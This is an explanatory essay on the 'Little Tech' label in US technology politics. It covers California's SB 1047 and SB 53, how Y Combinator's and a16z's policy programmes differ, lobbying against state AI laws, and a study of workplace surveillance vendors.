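Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention startups. He objected that the bill covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models", which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting.

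Newsom's objection was almost the opposite of the one YC and a16z made for startups. They said the bill would reach too many small companies, while he accepted that it covered only the largest models and saw that as a fault. A law based on his reasoning could have been worse for Little Tech, since a small company selling AI for medical decisions might have faced duties that SB 1047 would not have placed on it.

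Newsom did agree with the bill's opponents on some points. Like YC, he doubted that computing power was a good measure of danger, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He also asked a group of researchers led by Li to help develop new safeguards.

### How SB 53 separates large from small

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the $100 million training-cost threshold with a test of company size. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

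Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Only large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and release summaries of their risk assessments.

The startup with ten employees has no duties as a frontier developer under SB 53 either, because the law counts only the computing power a company itself uses towards the limit. The change from SB 1047 matters more to a startup that spends $150 million training one model before it has much to sell. SB 1047 would have required that company to hire an auditor every year, but under SB 53 it has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. This largely addresses a16z's complaint about well-funded startups.

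A revenue limit can miss small companies that do a great deal of harm, as Negrón had warned. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations on whether to change the law's definitions.

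## Do the people who speak for Little Tech want the same things?

Y Combinator and a16z both want to protect open-source AI and admit more skilled immigrants, and both opposed SB 1047. They differ over Big Tech. Y Combinator wants new laws to restrain the largest platforms, while a16z mostly wants lighter regulation and wants the government to let those platforms buy startups. The newer Little Tech Association combines parts of both programmes. Coworker.org still uses the label for startups that it wants governments to control more tightly.

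### What Y Combinator wants

In his June 2024 post, Tan made three main requests. He wanted lawmakers to protect open-source AI, and called fears about its misuse "overblown" so far. He wanted them to curb self-preferencing and to make the largest firms' products interoperable, meaning able to work with other companies' products. His model was the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. (He wrote that Big Tech lobbying had killed the bill in 2021, but its supporters were still pressing for a vote in November 2022.)

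His third request was a ban on noncompete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join or start a rival. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had just adopted such a ban, but a federal court struck it down that August. A ban would help startups hire experienced people from large companies and let some of those people found their own startups.

Tan's Senate testimony of 1 April 2025 focused on companies that depend on a larger firm's platform. One YC startup had built a tool to detect deepfake fraud, such as fake calls to elderly parents. Tan said that dominant platforms had refused the startup access to their APIs, which let one company's software use another's, and that the startup had to change its business. He also said that Apple had shut out Beeper, the messaging company whose founder visited the White House in 2022. He asked Congress to require open APIs and interoperability,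 limit how much platforms can favor their own products, and give antitrust enforcers stronger powers.

The deepfake example is hard to assess because Tan named neither the startup nor the platforms. He gave more detail about Beeper in a later essay, *The New Octopus*. He wrote that Apple cut off the company's access to iMessage in December 2023, and that four members of Congress from both parties asked the Justice Department to investigate. The essay also quotes the brief that YC filed in May 2025 in the government's monopoly case against Google. YC told the court that Google's dominance had created a "kill zone" in which investors hesitate to fund possible competitors. Tan would open Google's search index to rivals and end its payments for default placement on phones. He would force a company to spin off part of its business only if it refused such changes for years.

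None of these proposals would stop a large company from buying a startup, which suits YC because it also profits from such sales. When YC hired Lowe in 2023, Axios predicted he might need "a more delicate and nuanced approach to antitrust" than at Yelp because mergers are important to startups.

YC's Little Tech Competition Summit took place in Washington the day after Tan testified. The headliners were the FTC's Republican chairman, Andrew Ferguson, his Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, and Teresa Ribera, the European Union's competition chief. Senators Cory Booker, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, also spoke, as did Steve Bannon, the Trump strategist. Gazetteer SF reported that Bannon praised Khan's work to regulate Big Tech. a16z seems very unlikely to have chosen the same guests. The firm complains in its manifesto about a "regulation-crazed EU", and its founders endorsed Trump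 partly because of what Biden's regulators had done.

### What a16z wants

Besides its complaint about blocked sales of startups, a16z has a detailed position on AI, which Perault set out when he spoke to the Technology Policy Institute in February 2025. He wanted the government to punish harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. Laws against fraud, discrimination and monopoly already apply to AI, he argued, so lawmakers should first give enforcers the staff and technical knowledge to use them, and pass new laws only to fill gaps.

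Perault also opposes making developers assess in advance how people might misuse their products. On a Lawfare podcast, he said this was "really challenging for Little Tech", because a company needs a sizeable team or the money to hire someone else to do it.

He told the Technology Policy Institute that a16z wanted small companies to be able to compete and was not asking for "a handout". Tan says the same about YC's startups, but he thinks competition requires new duties for Apple and Google.

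| Issue | Y Combinator | a16z |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source AI | Protect it | Protect it |
| High-skilled immigration | Make it easier | Make it easier |
| SB 1047 | Opposed | Opposed |
| Self-preferencing | Limit it by law | Not mentioned |
| Access to large platforms | Require open APIs and interoperability | Not mentioned |
| Noncompete agreements | Ban them | Not mentioned |
| Sales of startups to large companies | Not mentioned | Stop blocking them |
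| Tax on unrealised gains | Not mentioned | Opposed |

The table compares Tan's post, testimony and essay to the manifesto, Perault's interview and a16z's later statement with Microsoft. The two programmes rarely contradict each other outright. Most differences are demands that only one investor makes.

### Do investors speak for startups?

Karpf called the a16z manifesto "just a VC wish list" within a week of its publication. He pointed out that the firm's partners are hardly libertarians, since they want the government both to leave their companies alone and to buy from them. In 2025 he told Gazetteer SF that Tan sincerely wanted to build a better world through startups, but that the movement's advocates were "arguing for the right for Big Tech to take over Little Tech firms" so that investors could cash out.

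The criticism fits a16z well, because the manifesto asks for that right, but it fits YC less well. If Congress had made Apple open iMessage to competitors, Beeper would have had a better chance of surviving on its own. YC would have made money from that too, but at Apple's expense. An investor's motives also don't settle whether a particular regulation would hurt small companies.

Martin Casado, an a16z partner who had campaigned against SB 1047, said in December 2024, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" He thought he should have a voice in the debate but not drive it, admitted that he had been driving it in California, and hoped that academics and technologists would take over (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*).

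Andreessen has a more specific conflict of interest. He has sat on the board of Meta for years, and Techdirt called Meta "the most anti-little tech company around". As a director, he has a duty to act in the interests of one of the giants that Little Tech is supposed to compete with.

Gary Shapiro, who runs the Consumer Technology Association, the industry's largest trade organisation, denied in January 2025 that there was any "schism" between Big Tech and Little Tech except in "extremely narrow areas". He added, "They agree on everything." Shapiro represents the whole industry, so he has a reason to play down divisions. His claim holds up fairly well for AI safety rules, since Google, Meta and OpenAI disliked SB 1047 as much as YC did. It does not hold up for platforms. Whether Apple may cut off a messaging app is a narrow question for most of the industry, but it decided Beeper's future.

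Charles Hudson, the founder of Precursor Ventures, which invests in very young companies, takes the opposite view from Shapiro. He told Gazetteer SF that people could once assume Google, a former startup, still cared about the problems of little companies. But the giants have since grown so large, he said, and control so much of the distribution of technology products, that small startups feel they have little in common with a company like Meta. Hudson also said that small startups can't afford to take part in politics, so large investors do it for them.

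YC and a16z speak for startups, but they may not represent them accurately. A founder may want to stay independent for twenty years, while the founder's investors need a sale within ten to pay back their own backers. On acquisitions, a16z takes the investor's position, which some founders would share.

### a16z's money and its allies

a16z has far more money for politics than the companies it speaks for. On top of the $7.2 billion of April 2024, it raised another $15 billion for investments in January 2026. Karpf put its contributions to political action committees at nearly $50 million between December 2023 and July 2024. By April 2025 the total was about $89 million, of which $67 million had gone to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group, according to Gazetteer SF.

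Andreessen and Horowitz wrote in their manifesto that their firm's political efforts were "entirely focused on defending Little Tech". By that description, three quarters of the money for defending Little Tech had gone into cryptocurrency politics. Karpf wrote that Fairshake had spent $10 million against Representative Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman in their 2024 primaries.

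The firm's next large political project was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that a16z backed in August 2025 along with Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that the network planned to spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly candidates from both parties and opposing others. The $100 million was the whole network's budget, so a16z's share was smaller. OpenAI was by then worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which makes it an odd ally for a defender of Little Tech.

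a16z had already found a bigger ally. On 1 November 2024, four months after the manifesto, Andreessen and Horowitz published a joint statement with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. "Little Tech and Big Tech can work successfully together," wrote Nadella, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI for startups*. They described Little Tech as "small businesses and startups", a wider definition than the manifesto's.

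The four men wanted governments to regulate the misuse of AI, and only where the benefits exceeded the costs, including those to startups. They asked for legal protection for open-source models, public pools of data for developers, and changes to government purchasing so that more startups could sell to governments. They also argued that copyright law should not stop machines from learning from published works, which would help Microsoft at least as much as it would help a startup.

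Nadella and colleagues also wrote that regulators should not "tilt the playing field to advantage any one platform". They didn't mention self-preferencing or acquisitions, and they acknowledged that their companies "might not agree on everything". Microsoft described its role as building infrastructure that "only a Big Tech company" could afford and making it available to startups. Those startups are Microsoft's customers, and some may also be its competitors.

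The statement is good evidence for Shapiro's view, at least as it applies to a16z. If Little Tech's best-known defender agrees with Microsoft on open-source AI, copyright and the aims of regulation, the two sides' disagreements over AI law can't be very deep.

### Officials take up the label

Politicians were using the label by the end of 2024. When Trump chose Gail Slater to run the Justice Department's antitrust division that December, he accused Big Tech of "stifling competition" and cracking down on the rights of Americans, "as well as those of Little Tech!", according to a 2026 Semafor article. In February 2025, Vance told an AI summit in Paris that American laws would keep "Big Tech, Little Tech and all other developers on a level playing field", according to The Journal.

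Like Tan, Trump presented Little Tech as a victim of Big Tech. Vance promised to treat both alike. He also complained that foreign governments were considering tighter rules for American technology companies, a complaint that Apple and Google could have supported.

### The American Innovators Network

On 2 April 2025, the day of YC's summit, a16z and YC announced a joint lobbying group, the American Innovators Network. The other founding partners were the startups Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph. Axios (2025) reported that the group's first executive director, Vanessa Day, had advised the former Republican House speaker Paul Ryan. Lowe said at the launch that "six or so huge companies" could not be allowed to dictate policy.

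The American Innovators Network named its partners in its launch announcement but didn't disclose how much each pays. A year later it claimed more than 30 partners. Its published list has 31 names, but two are a16z and Speedrun, a16z's own programme for young startups (American Innovators Network, 2026). No Big Tech company is on the list, though Meta bought a 49% stake in one of the partners, Scale AI, in June 2025.

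The network's main cause has been to limit state AI laws. *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (City & State, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the network sent New York's legislators a memo against the RAISE Act, which would impose safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. In *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* (American Innovators Network), it also asked US senators to support a "temporary pause" on state AI regulation and promised to mobilise its supporters in all 50 states. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against such a pause in July 2025.

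Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws in December. The American Innovators Network applauded it in its *AIN Executive Order Statement*, calling the "50-state regulatory patchwork" an "existential threat to Little Tech." Johnston (2026), a critic of a16z, wrote in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* that the firm "successfully pushed for" the order.

a16z makes the same argument under its own name. State legislators had proposed more than 1,000 AI laws in 2025, and the costs would fall hardest on "startups and entrepreneurs, what we call Little Tech", a16z warned. Perault argued that Congress should set the rules for a national market, while states policed conduct within their own borders.

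The burden of a patchwork of state laws depends on which companies each law covers. A two-person company can't study 50 different laws, but California's SB 53 spares smaller developers its heaviest duties. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the American Innovators Network thanked her in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* for amendments that recognised "the unique needs of Little Tech", though it still complained about the patchwork.

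State laws about the use of AI, for example in hiring, can affect many more small companies than laws about the largest models. The network's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is therefore strongest for laws about use. Yet the network is more willing to leave these laws to the states. Its statement on Trump's order accepted that states have "an important role to play in regulating AI use".

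Large AI companies would also benefit from a federal override. The dispute continued in September 2026, when a super PAC that OpenAI's president helped to fund was trying to override state AI laws, according to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026). YC's position is less clear than a16z's. The network listed YC as a partner when it asked for the pause, but Tan did not ask for a federal override in his post, testimony or essay.

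### A trade association without the giants

The Little Tech Association appeared in the summer of 2026 with a programme closer to YC's. In July nearly 200 startups, including YC and the privacy company Proton, signed its letters asking Trump and two senior officials not to ban open AI models from China. The signatories warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, and they proposed targeted safeguards instead (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

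More than 35 companies had signed the letter against self-preferencing in 2022, so Constantin was wrong to call this the first time that Silicon Valley's "little guys" had organised against the industry's giants. The new opponents, Anthropic and OpenAI, were startups that had become large enough for smaller ones to fear.

In August the association supported Trump's nominee for antitrust chief, Adam Candeub, who had written about how a dominant search engine can steer users towards its own services. The Little Tech Association (2026) also told senators it was worried about a possible settlement in the government's monopoly case against Apple. A weak settlement could leave Apple's restrictions on messaging apps, smartwatches and digital wallets in place.

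The association also wants "right-sizing rules so small teams aren't crushed by compliance costs", as quoted by Silicon Florist. a16z makes the same complaint about regulation, but the association combines it with YC's demands for open systems and for employees' freedom to change jobs. These demands are compatible because a government can exempt a small company from paperwork and still forbid Apple to block the company's app.

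The latest use of the label found so far is in a podcast episode from 1 October 2026, "Who Speaks for Little Tech?" The guest was Harry Godfrey, executive director of the Little Tech Association, which he said had over 240 members. He complained that some Washington groups claim to represent startups but depend on support from the largest companies (Lawson 2026, *Harry Godfrey (Little Tech Association)*). When startups ask for competition policy, he said, these groups go "curiously silent" or oppose it. The interview was friendly, because Lawson works for the browser company Vivaldi, which is a member of the association.

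Godfrey's test is a useful one, and a16z doesn't do very well on it, though the firm is not a front for Big Tech.

### The workers' version

Coworker.org still uses "Little Tech" in its older, critical sense. In June 2025 it published *Little Tech Goes Global* (Negrón et al.), a study of workplace surveillance in Mexico, Colombia, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya and India. The study reports that small vendors, many with money from Silicon Valley investors, sell employers software that tracks workers by GPS and facial recognition, as well as models that predict union activity. Some sanitation workers had to pay fines for resting while they wore "wellness" devices. In Mexico and Colombia, some companies visited workers' homes and collected data on their families.

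Punishing harmful uses, as Perault prefers, could in principle cover all of this. But Negrón and colleagues found that several of these countries seldom enforced the privacy laws they already had. The researchers want stronger enforcement, which Perault also recommends for the United States, and they want vendors to be open about how their algorithms treat workers. The impact assessments that Perault finds too demanding for Little Tech would require vendors to look for such harms before employers started using their products.
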